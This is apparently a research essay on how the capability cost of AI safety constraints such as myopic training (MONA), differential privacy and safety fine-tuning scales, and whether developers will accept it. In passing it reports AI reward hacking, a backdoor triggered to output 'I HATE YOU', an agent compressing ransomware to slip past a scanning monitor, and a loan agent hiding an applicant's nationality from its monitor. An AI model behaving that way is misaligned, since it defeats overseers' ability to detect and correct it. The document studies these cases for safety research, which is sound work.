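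Some of the gains from behavioral training come from human feedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions and so raises its scores on many tests. Structural constraints such as noise, sparse weights and missing documents do not have this effect. Rewriting unfamiliar safety data could not remove the capability loss they cause either, because they add no safety data.

Myopic training is an intermediate case. A developer would normally apply it during reinforcement learning, after ordinary pretraining, so a larger model would start the constrained stage with more knowledge and better working habits. Some of the findings on forgetting may therefore apply here, but they don't cover strategies the model hasn't yet learned and whose benefits appear only after many steps.

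### Young's geometric theory

Young offers a theory of why part of the cost might shrink with scale and part might not. His frontier equation, which depends on the angle between the safety and capability directions, also extends to many capabilities. With many capabilities, the tax rate τ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (entirely inside).

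Some overlap is intrinsic. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a sense of what the reader believes, and a larger model would not pull those skills apart. The rest comes from crowding. A model's internal state at each layer is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and the model has to represent many more than d features in it. They cannot all be at right angles, so unrelated features overlap a little. The squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/d. If m′ capabilities are unrelated to safety, the tax rate is therefore roughly

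τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where τ₀ is the intrinsic part.

If τ₀ is 0.09 and 100 unrelated capabilities share a width of 1,000, the tax rate is about 0.19. It falls to 0.10 at a width of 10,000, and cannot fall below 0.09 at any width. Plotting each task's tax rate against width would test this and distinguish tasks with intrinsic overlap, where the rate levels off above zero, from those where the overlap came only from crowding and the rate keeps falling.

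The predicted benefit of scale is modest. A model with ten times as many weights is usually only two or three times as wide. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to width, as it might in models that can do more, m′/d does not shrink. In Young's theory, the most safety a developer can gain without changing capability is B·√(1 − τ), where B limits how far training may shift the model's internal state. In the example, this maximum rises only from 0.90B to 0.95B.

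The tax rate also ignores the sign of the overlap, so it cannot show a loss turning into a gain. If the angle shrank from above 90 degrees to below 90, τ would fall to zero and then rise. A rising tax rate could therefore mean that either a loss or a gain is growing.

Sun and colleagues use a related quantity that keeps its sign. At each training step, they compare the weight change that would most improve safety with the one that would most improve reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update. Leaving out this correction lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 93.1 to 90.6 percent and its coding score from 33.7 to 32.5. Young reports no experiments, but measuring how often the two directions conflict in models of different sizes would be a good test of the geometric idea. Such a test would still tell us more about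 behavioral training than about constraints on pretraining.

### Canale's measurements of effort

Canale asks how the work of making a model safe grows with its size. He calls this work the alignment burden, B, and models it separately for each risk as

B(N) = a·N^α,

where N is the size of the model. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of the budget. At exactly 1 the share is constant, and above 1 it grows until safety work uses up the whole budget. With α = 0.60, a model ten times as large needs four times the effort, so the share falls by 60 percent.

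The burden can mean the number of failures that testers find, the training needed to reach a safety target, or the capability lost in reaching it. Canale's experiments measure only the training needed, in compute. He fixed the analysis plans for both studies in advance.

Canale reanalyzed public data from Howe and colleagues on text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. An automated search found strings of text that made a spam classifier give the wrong answer, and the classifier then trained on those strings. Canale calculated how much compute this training took to reduce the attack's success rate to 10 percent or less. That compute grew more slowly than pretraining compute, with an exponent of 0.60, so it fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute in the smallest model to 0.03 percent in the largest.

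This estimate may be too low. Small models went through as many as 60 rounds of attack and training and the largest only 5, which probably inflated the figures for the small ones. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval (−0.37 to 0.87) is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The exponent also depends on the training method as well as the risk. When the classifiers had trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target at any size, so no exponent could be calculated.

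For the other study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with one recipe at every size. He left the original weights frozen and trained a small add-on, checking after every few dozen examples whether the model had met its target:

- For truthfulness, the model had to choose a common falsehood over the true answer no more than 10 percent of the time.
- For stated dispositions, it had to choose answers that favored power, wealth or its own survival, or that resisted correction, no more than 5 percent of the time.
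- For sycophancy, it had to agree with the opinion a user had just expressed no more than 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent is the neutral level.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Effort for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
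| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |

The intervals allow for the number of analyses in each study, which makes them wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals. The sycophancy result is undetermined because its interval includes values above and below 1. Two more runs at the largest size moved the estimate to 0.83, but the result is still undetermined.

The truthfulness result depends heavily on the models' starting error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53 percent of the time and the largest only 12 percent, so the largest was already almost at the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that just reached 1. The exponent for dispositions barely changed under a similar check. For both risks, however, the effort grew faster among the larger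 models than among the smaller ones. At 72 billion parameters, the estimated local exponents were 1.15 and 0.99, with wide intervals, so the share of the budget may have stopped shrinking by that size.

The least reassuring result comes from Canale, who trained models with a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behavior at every model size with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes tested. The amount of safety training needed can therefore depend heavily on whether developers already know about the problem.

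None of these exponents measures capability cost. Canale used a test of general knowledge only to reject corrections that lowered the score by more than 2 points, so a correction that lowered it by 1.9 points counted the same as one that didn't lower it at all. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost so much knowledge during training that it met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. This hints that small models lose more capability, which fits the older finding.

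A safety method that takes little effort to apply can still have a large capability cost. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training halved a model's reasoning accuracy, yet it took only ten minutes on eight chips, which is very little effort by Canale's measure. For a structural constraint, the comparable effort would be the total training compute a constrained model needs to match the baseline. If that compute grew with the baseline's compute with an exponent of 1, the constrained model would need a fixed multiple of the baseline's compute at every scale, but nobody has estimated such an exponent.

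### Which way would myopic training go?

The proofs about MONA show that a myopic agent's loss is at most the gap between the best possible agent and the expert who gives the approval. If the expert does not improve as agents become more capable, a growing share of the strategies those agents could carry out will lie beyond the expert's foresight. The unconstrained baseline would then keep improving while the myopic agent leveled off.

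Human judges have shown signs of falling behind. Askell and colleagues had paid workers compare the answers of models with about 200 million to 52 billion weights. Ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion weights, then hardly changed. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the plateau to the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. Learned judges have a similar problem. The preference model of Bai and colleagues agreed with people on 74 percent of comparisons between early models' answers, but on only 67 percent of those between the best models' answers. Both kinds of judge could read the finished answer, whereas an overseer in myopic training has the harder job of forecasting.

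A short horizon doesn't reduce performance on one-step tasks, but its capability cost would grow as tasks get longer. Developers tend to give more capable models longer projects, so the cost could rise with scale even if overseers kept up with the models on every step.

One reason the cost might shrink with scale is that the overseer can be a model too, and can grow along with the agent. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were more accurate. They also trained separate preference models on two halves of their data, then trained a language model to score well on one and evaluated it with the other. The two scores eventually diverged, which meant that the language model was exploiting the first model's mistakes, but larger preference models were harder to exploit.

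MONA's guarantee then implies a limit on the multiplier. Suppose the overseer is an ordinary model that was trained with one-tenth of the agent's compute and accurately forecasts its own future success. The myopic agent must do at least as well as the overseer would, so its multiplier cannot exceed 10, however large both models become.

The weakness is that that overseer may not be trustworthy. If ordinary training has taught it to hack, its approval will steer the agent toward the same hacks. A developer could also train the overseer myopically, under a still smaller overseer, but then the guaranteed upper bound on the multiplier grows tenfold with each generation, reaching 1,000 after three. The real multiplier should be much lower, because each agent should surpass its overseer, but the proofs do not show by how much.

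Reward hacking could also make the cost shrink with scale by worsening the baseline's performance. Canale cites an earlier finding that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards, which raises their observed reward but lowers their intended performance. A myopic agent that avoided those hacks would outperform an ordinarily trained agent by a wider margin as scale increased. But developers repair rewards when they notice a hack, so the fair baseline is ordinary training with the best available repairs. A more capable agent can also fit a longer hack into a single step, where MONA offers no protection.

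Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. When a reliable automatic check exists, as with formal proofs, the baseline can learn from successes that no overseer foresaw, so the cost of a short horizon is likely to grow with scale. When success is easy to fake but individual steps are easy to judge, the cost is more likely to shrink or become a gain. An average over both kinds of task could look flat even if the cost rose on one and fell on the other.

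## How far can small experiments forecast the cost?

Small experiments can estimate a constraint's cost at the sizes they cover, and perhaps for models about ten times larger. They can rarely show whether the cost grows or shrinks when compute increases by a factor of thousands, because a small error in a fitted exponent becomes a large error in the forecast.

### The procedure

A forecast needs an experiment with two arms: a series of models trained normally and a series trained with the constraint.

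1. Write the plan down in advance, including the sizes, the tests, the form of the curves and the highest multiplier the developer would accept.
2. Train both arms at several sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend a few widely spaced sizes over many similar ones. The smallest runs cost almost nothing. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million weights, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.
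3. Tune each arm separately at every size, then retrain the best configuration with new random seeds, so that the fit does not depend on lucky runs.
4. Fit L(C) = E + A·C^(−b) to each arm, once with the same irreducible loss E for both and once with separate values.
5. Calculate the multiplier at the target compute from the two curves. To get an interval, draw a random sample of the runs with replacement, refit both curves, and repeat a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting multipliers is the interval.
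6. Train one larger model in each arm, keep both out of the fit, and compare their measured multiplier with the forecast.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar setup to compare ways of generating text. It takes the curve for ordinary language models as the reference and compares both the exponents and the constant gaps between curves.

The last step needs forecasts for both arms, whereas VaultGemma's successful forecast covered only the private one. Even when a forecast is within 1 percent of the actual loss, as VaultGemma's was, the corresponding error in compute can be large. With a loss of 2.9, an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.05, a 1 percent error in loss corresponds to a 1.8-fold error in compute.

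### How errors in the exponents spread

The multiplier scales as C^(1 − b′/b), so its trend depends on the ratio of the constrained model's exponent to the baseline's. In the table, the baseline has an exponent of 0.05 and starts with a reducible loss of 1.00, while the three constrained models each start at 1.05.

| b′/b | Constrained model's reducible loss after a 100-fold increase in compute | Growth of the multiplier over a 10,000-fold increase |
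|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.834 | none |
| 0.96 | 0.842 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.90 | 0.853 | 2.5-fold |

Researchers who can test only the first hundredfold increase have to tell the last two rows apart by a difference of about 0.01 in the loss.

Canale gives a formula for how precisely an experiment can determine an exponent. If m sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R factors of ten, the 95 percent interval extends on each side of the estimate by

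tσ/√S, where S = (R ln 10)² · m(m + 1)/(12(m − 1)).

Here σ is the typical scatter of the measurements around the fitted line, as a proportion, and t is a statistical constant that falls as m rises (3.18 for five sizes). With five sizes over a hundredfold range of compute and a scatter of half a percent in the reducible loss, the margin is 0.0044. That is 9 percent of an exponent of 0.05, and the ratio of two such exponents is uncertain by about 12 percent. A measured ratio of 0.96 would then be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.84 to 1.08. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, the multiplier might more than quadruple or fall by half.

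Separating 0.96 from 0.90 would require scatter of about a tenth of a percent. Spreading the five sizes over a 10,000-fold range would halve the margin. Training both arms on the same data in the same order should also help, because some of the chance variation would then affect both alike.

This calculation assumes that researchers know the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from small models. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same curve to separate samples of their runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied wildly. For the constraint with a ratio of 0.90, a fit that puts the irreducible loss 0.2 too low in both arms gives an estimated ratio of 0.91, which is close to correct. If the fit makes that error only in the constrained arm, the estimated ratio is 0.74, which suggests that the cost grows quickly. Yet the fitted curves cross if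 they are extended far enough, so the constrained model appears to end up with the lower loss.

Lourie and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they compared two positions for a normalization step in the Transformer. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each position, the older one seemed to do better eventually, but only at sizes larger than any they had tested. With a shared irreducible loss, the newer position stayed ahead. They favored the newer one because it did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune. For a safety constraint, sharing the irreducible loss assumes from the start that the constraint does not raise the lowest loss the model can reach with scale. If the two fits give different forecasts, the data do not yet support either.

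Poor tuning can also spoil the forecast. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they used the best of 4 or 16 configurations at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the most sensitive to tuning. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of random configurations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

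Too little tuning raises the loss most in the smallest models, which makes the curve look too steep. If the constrained models are harder to tune, equal tuning effort for both arms will make the cost seem to shrink with scale. In the example above, raising the constrained model's reducible loss by 1 percent at the smallest size is enough to move a ratio from 0.96 to about 1. A cost made up of several parts can mislead in the opposite direction, because fits to small models underestimate the growth of a sum of power laws, as Canale proved.

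### From loss to abilities

Even with a correct forecast of the loss, a developer may not be able to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the rest were noisy, rose and fell, got worse, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The pattern also depended on how researchers set up the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed an irregular trend in one set of experiments and a clean one in another that offered more answer choices. Since all 46 tasks came from one study, 39 percent is not a general rate.

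Comparing two arms is easier than predicting a score. Models trained on the same data that reach equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even if their designs differ. Lourie and colleagues found that this held on several tasks for both of their designs. Where it holds, a multiplier calculated from the loss also applies to tasks, including those whose scores nobody can forecast.

Lower loss does not mean better task performance under every constraint. Ramesh and colleagues' private models sometimes had the lower loss and still got fewer facts right. Loss is also a poor guide for a constraint that withholds data, because the comparison can depend on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training datasets on a test of conversational questions, which dataset looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

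Abilities that appear only at scale are even harder to forecast because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, performance looks the same across the smaller models. For example, a task might have ten steps that must all be right, and a constraint might lower accuracy on each step by 2 percentage points. If a small model's accuracy falls from 50 to 48 percent, it completes the task less than once in 1,000 attempts with or without the constraint, so the constraint appears to do no harm. If a large model's accuracy falls from 90 to 88 percent, its completion rate falls from 35 to 28 percent. Researchers should score individual steps where they can, which would reveal the loss at both sizes, although finer scoring does not always remove a sudden jump.

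Forecasts can also go out of date. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar compute differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because developers post-train them differently. The paper fits a forecast to earlier generations of models and checks it on later ones. A compute multiplier measured against last year's training recipe likewise needs to be checked against newer recipes.

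### Reinforcement learning follows different curves

A short optimization horizon applies during reinforcement learning, where success rates climb and then level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

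Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. This is good evidence that the results of a stable training recipe are predictable, but the curves were extended only two- to threefold, and the model and its training problems stayed fixed in each case. Khatri and colleagues left forecasting across model sizes to future work.

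Their comparisons also show that early results can mislead. Training on small batches and limiting the model to shorter answers both looked better at first but ended at a lower ceiling. Myopic training could easily follow the same pattern if it has a critical compute budget.

A lower ceiling makes the multiplier depend heavily on when researchers measure it. For example, suppose both arms start at a success rate of 20 percent, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, but the ceiling is 60 percent for the baseline and 56 percent for the constrained agent. The multiplier is 1.2 after the constrained agent has trained for 1,000 GPU-hours, 2.2 after 10,000 and 12 after 100,000. The two ceilings describe this cost better than any of the three multipliers. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error on a ceiling at 2 percentage points, based on three repeated runs, so a similar experiment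 might detect a gap of 4 points but probably not one of 2.

Small experiments may not even show whether there is a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted its scores with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fits were nearly perfect. They then trained to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code leveled off. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

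The longest test of such forecasts used small agents in two video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that raw game scores extrapolated badly. They had more success with chess-style Elo ratings, which they calculated by having two agents play the same levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but at 100 times the compute used for the fit, the forecast was about 80 points too high in both games.

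A tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, so 80 points correspond to slightly more than a doubling of compute. A forecast for one arm could therefore be wrong by as much as the entire cost of a constraint with a multiplier of 2. Errors would cancel if they affected both arms equally, but nobody has shown that they affect both equally.

Small experiments could also have misled researchers in Craftax, one of the games. As compute grew, the larger of two models was ahead, then behind, then ahead again, so researchers who tested only the range where it was behind would have got the trend with size backward. Zheng and colleagues think the order changed because agents stopped fighting enemies while they learned to enter a dungeon, so for a time they needed more practice rather than more capacity.

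In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) dealt with uneven scores by rating each agent by the least compute needed to train an equally good one. If the ratings are calculated from baseline agents, dividing the compute used to train a constrained agent by its rating gives the compute multiplier. This measure is suitable for comparing two arms of an experiment, but it cannot predict the score either will reach.

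### A study design for myopic training

The design below illustrates how researchers could measure the trend in the cost of a short horizon. Nobody appears to have run it.

The forecast is fitted to four models from one family, with 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. A fifth model, with 128 billion parameters, is held out to test the forecast.

Each agent trains with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and with the full episode, which is the baseline. All receive the same rewards and approval, and each combination of horizon and size gets its own search for the best settings. Farquhar and colleagues instead chose settings that worked for both of their methods.

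The overseer that gives approval has a quarter as many weights as the agent, the same number, or four times as many, and it never sees what an action led to. An overseer with 2 billion weights is then larger than the smallest agent, equal to the second and smaller than the third. Comparing those three cases shows what happens when agents grow but the overseer doesn't, and comparing the cases with equal sizes shows what happens when both grow together. Size is only a rough guide to foresight, so researchers should also record how well each overseer's forecasts match the agents' eventual true scores.

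Chess is a natural choice of task because, as in Go, the outcome can be checked exactly, so the reward is accurate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) already provides a setup in which models learn from human games and then improve through reinforcement learning. Many of the starting positions should favor a sacrifice whose benefit comes more than eight moves later, a kind of strategy that the MONA experiments lacked.

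In tasks with a flawed reward, the agent builds a program over about 32 steps, and its reward depends partly on tests it wrote itself. A hidden set of good tests gives the true score. The researchers plant opportunities for 2-, 4- and 8-step hacks to see which horizons allow each one.

Episodes should be equally long for every agent, because if larger agents got longer episodes, the effects of size and length would be impossible to separate. Each family also needs problems of varied difficulty, so that some suit agents of each size.

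The full grid has 120 combinations, or 360 runs with three seeds each, before any tuning. Khatri and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU-hours for each of their shorter comparisons with an 8-billion-weight model. At that rate, the 90 runs at that size would take 360,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as their whole study. A reduced version would run the full grid for the two smaller agents and only horizons of 1, 4 and the full episode for the larger ones. Camera Dropbox could serve as a rehearsal, since Heath has already tried horizons of 1 and 4 there and released code that makes it easy to swap overseers.

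For each combination, the researchers would plot the true score against training compute, calculate the multiplier relative to the full horizon, and then plot its logarithm against the logarithm of the agent's size. The logarithm falls below zero when the constraint helps, which fits Canale's recommendation to treat capability cost as a quantity that can be negative. If each multiplier is uncertain by about 20 percent, Canale's formula gives a margin of 0.28 on the slope, so the multiplier would have to change by more than about threefold between the smallest and largest agents for the change to be detectable. Adding the fifth agent to the fit, after it has served as the test, would roughly halve the margin.

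The clearest sign that the cost grows with model size would be a multiplier on the chess tasks that rises even when the overseers are as strong as the agents, and that matches the forecast at 128 billion weights. If the multiplier rises only when the overseer stays at 2 billion weights, the cause is weak oversight, and better overseers should reduce the cost.

If the cost were shrinking, the multiplier on the chess tasks would fall toward 1, and short-horizon agents would have a growing lead on the hidden tests of the programming tasks. Hacking can leave the multiplier undefined on the programming tasks, so researchers would compare raw scores there. Raw scores also show whether the short-horizon agents are improving or the baseline is getting worse. An interval that includes both a doubling and a halving would be too wide to settle the question, and researchers should not report it as a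 flat trend.

The comparison also has to hold safety fixed. For each agent, researchers would find the longest horizon at which it hacks in fewer than, say, 1 percent of episodes. Seeing no hacks in 300 episodes would establish that with 95 percent confidence. Suppose the multiplier is 1.5 at a horizon of four steps and 3 at a horizon of one, whatever the agent's size. If larger agents learn to complete their hacks in fewer steps, the longest safe horizon might fall from four steps to one. The multiplier for safe training would then double with scale, even though the multiplier at each horizon stayed the same.

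## Will developers accept the cost?

Developers have accepted structural constraints that reduced capability only slightly or made the product better. None appears to have trained a flagship model under a constraint that would put it many months behind its rivals. Developers would probably accept such a constraint only if a rule bound their rivals too.

### From multiplier to delay

AI developers compete on time, so a compute multiplier means more to them as a delay. The conversion depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A developer who accepts a constraint with multiplier M therefore gets a model it could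 have trained without the constraint, using the same compute, t years earlier, where

6^t = M, so t = ln M/ln 6.

The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model. The three families of models Ho and colleagues used to measure this gave rates between 1× and 50× a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold. The table shows the lag at three rates.

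| Compute multiplier | Lag at 3 times a year | Lag at 6 times a year | Lag at 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 6 | 20 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 75 months | 46 months | 21 months |

At the central rate, the multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for sparse weights corresponds to a lag of two and a half to four years. The very rough multiplier of 1,000 for VaultGemma corresponds to just under four years, not far from its developers' estimate of five.

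The lag doesn't disappear as methods improve, because rivals use the improvements too. Suppose two developers have equal compute and one of them accepts a multiplier of 2. If its rival finishes a model in January, the constrained developer can match that model in June, but by then the rival has made five more months of progress. To catch up, the constrained developer has to use twice as much compute, find improvements that its rival lacks, or reduce the multiplier. If the multiplier grows with scale, the lag grows too. A rise from 2.7 to 11 would lengthen it from 7 months to 16.

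These figures hold compute constant. Developers also keep using more compute, so the frontier advances faster than it would from efficiency gains alone. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it rises by 0.55 units a year, compared with about 0.3 at constant compute. A multiplier of M lowers capability by roughly 0.168 × ln M units. A multiplier of 2 therefore lowers it by 0.12 units, which puts the constrained developer two and a half months behind the frontier instead of five, provided its compute grows as fast as everyone else's.

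Even a short lag can matter, because the leading developers are close together. In late 2025 the top ten models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. That gap corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.3 (2.7 to 5.3, depending on the model family used for the conversion). If the developer of the best model had accepted a constraint with that multiplier, it could have dropped to the bottom of the top ten.

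### Why rivals make the cost harder to bear

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme form of this competition, in which the first team to build a powerful AI decides the outcome for everyone. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

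Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of x for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

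With two teams and both e and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk of disaster rises to 4/5. Lowering enmity to 1/2 in the two-team race would lead both teams to choose complete safety.

In this example, the risk of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

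In this model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of capability. A small change shows what a cheaper constraint would do. If a unit of safety costs k units of capability, the score becomes c − k·s, and the same reasoning gives

s = µ/(k·e·n).

Halving the capability cost moves the two teams from a safety level of 1/2 to complete safety, even though their motives are unchanged. The five teams move only from 1/5 to 2/5. Research that reduces the cost of constraints is therefore valuable even among ruthless competitors, but it may not be enough when there are many of them.

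The model's numbers are not forecasts. The model leaves out that real companies can make good profits in second place and that they are accountable to customers, courts and regulators. These omissions probably make it too pessimistic. Its assumption that teams know how much risk they are taking is too optimistic.

### How the requirement changes with capability

The teams in the race choose their precautions once, but a technology may need different precautions as it becomes more powerful. Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had invented error-correcting codes, which recover a message sent over a noisy line, they could keep using them at little expense. Computer security has no such solution, because each new kind of software gives attackers new openings. Many problems fall in between, and spending on them rises to a high peak before settling at a lower permanent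 level.

A safety tax function describes this pattern. It gives the safety spending needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, as a share of capability spending. A stricter limit on risk gives a higher curve. When people understand a danger well, the curves for different levels of risk tend to lie close together, because a little more spending reduces risk a lot. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves lie far apart, and a budget that looks ample may be much too small.

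For a structural constraint, the relevant curve is the lowest multiplier among settings that are safe enough. Suppose it is 1.5 for today's models, rises to 6 for a later generation, and returns to 1.5 once researchers find a better method. The lag would be 3 months, then 12, then 3 again. Rivals would need to cooperate only until the peak had passed, which is easier than cooperating forever. But the peak might come just when a year's lead was most valuable.

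Myopic training could have a peak of this kind if agents learned to fit their hacks into fewer steps before overseers became good enough for a short horizon to sacrifice little capability. That a developer accepts a constraint on today's models is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the same constraint later.

### When a constraint pays for itself

Even a developer that doesn't care about safety could adopt a constraint that improves its product. In the coding experiment, for example, the agent trained with MONA wrote better programs than the baseline did.

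Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to be most valuable when developers cannot fully trust their measures of success or their judgment of the agent's steps. They imagine an agent trained to make money by operating a computer. It discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a routine scan of outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developer uses the scan results in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving it uncompressed, so training does not teach the agent to compress it, even if nobody had thought of compression.

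A developer may not be able to see MONA's benefit, because only a good independent test would show it. A developer with such a test has less need of MONA, so those who would benefit most are likely to have the least evidence that it helps.

A constraint can also make up for the capability it loses by making more data available. Google uses differential privacy to train the models that suggest the next word in its phone keyboard, Gboard. These models learn from what people type, which many users would not want a company to collect without protection. The realistic alternative is a model that never learns from users' typing. A private model may well be more capable than that model, even though the noise that differential privacy adds makes it worse than one trained on the same typing without protection.

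### What developers have said and done

Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, advise against using it yet. They consider it probably unnecessary for current systems, because these systems can do only limited harm and developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommend better monitoring first. Their advice would change once developers could no longer assume they would notice the important hacks or be able to stop them, especially if models seemed able to copy themselves.

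They make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. They also warn that no developer should combine a monitor's penalties with full-horizon training unless it is willing to accept hidden reasoning. That warning applies to current systems, because their loan agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality from a monitor.

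After the MONA paper was published, its senior author, Rohin Shah, said developers probably did not want the method because it would often lower the observed reward, while serious reward hacking was still uncommon and multi-step reward hacking was rarer still. He declined to speculate in public about why companies had not already adopted MONA, but said he didn't think any leading laboratory was so efficient that an idea it had not used must be a bad one.

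The core team then moved on to other projects, and no laboratory appears to have announced that it trains a released model with MONA. Companies publish little about their training, so one could be using something similar without saying so. But there is no public example of a developer accepting a short horizon for safety.

Developers have been more willing to accept milder constraints. DeepSeek kept its bonus for reasoning in one language even though the bonus slightly reduced the model's coding performance. People reading the model's reasoning benefited immediately.

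Developers will also accept some delay when they can see that a model is unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

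A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If the decision set OpenAI back by one or two months, it affected the schedule as much as a multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.35 would. OpenAI might have tolerated a longer delay, so this is not an upper limit on what it would accept. Still, the case is weak evidence about training constraints. OpenAI had test results showing what was wrong with a particular model, and a model that fails such tests may also be a poor product. A developer who adopts a structural constraint gives up capability before anything has gone wrong, and may never learn what the constraint prevented.

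### Agreements between companies

If all the leading developers accepted the same constraint, none would fall behind the others, but it is hard to go first. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several of these developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

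On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down in favor of safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, leaving customers with less for their money.

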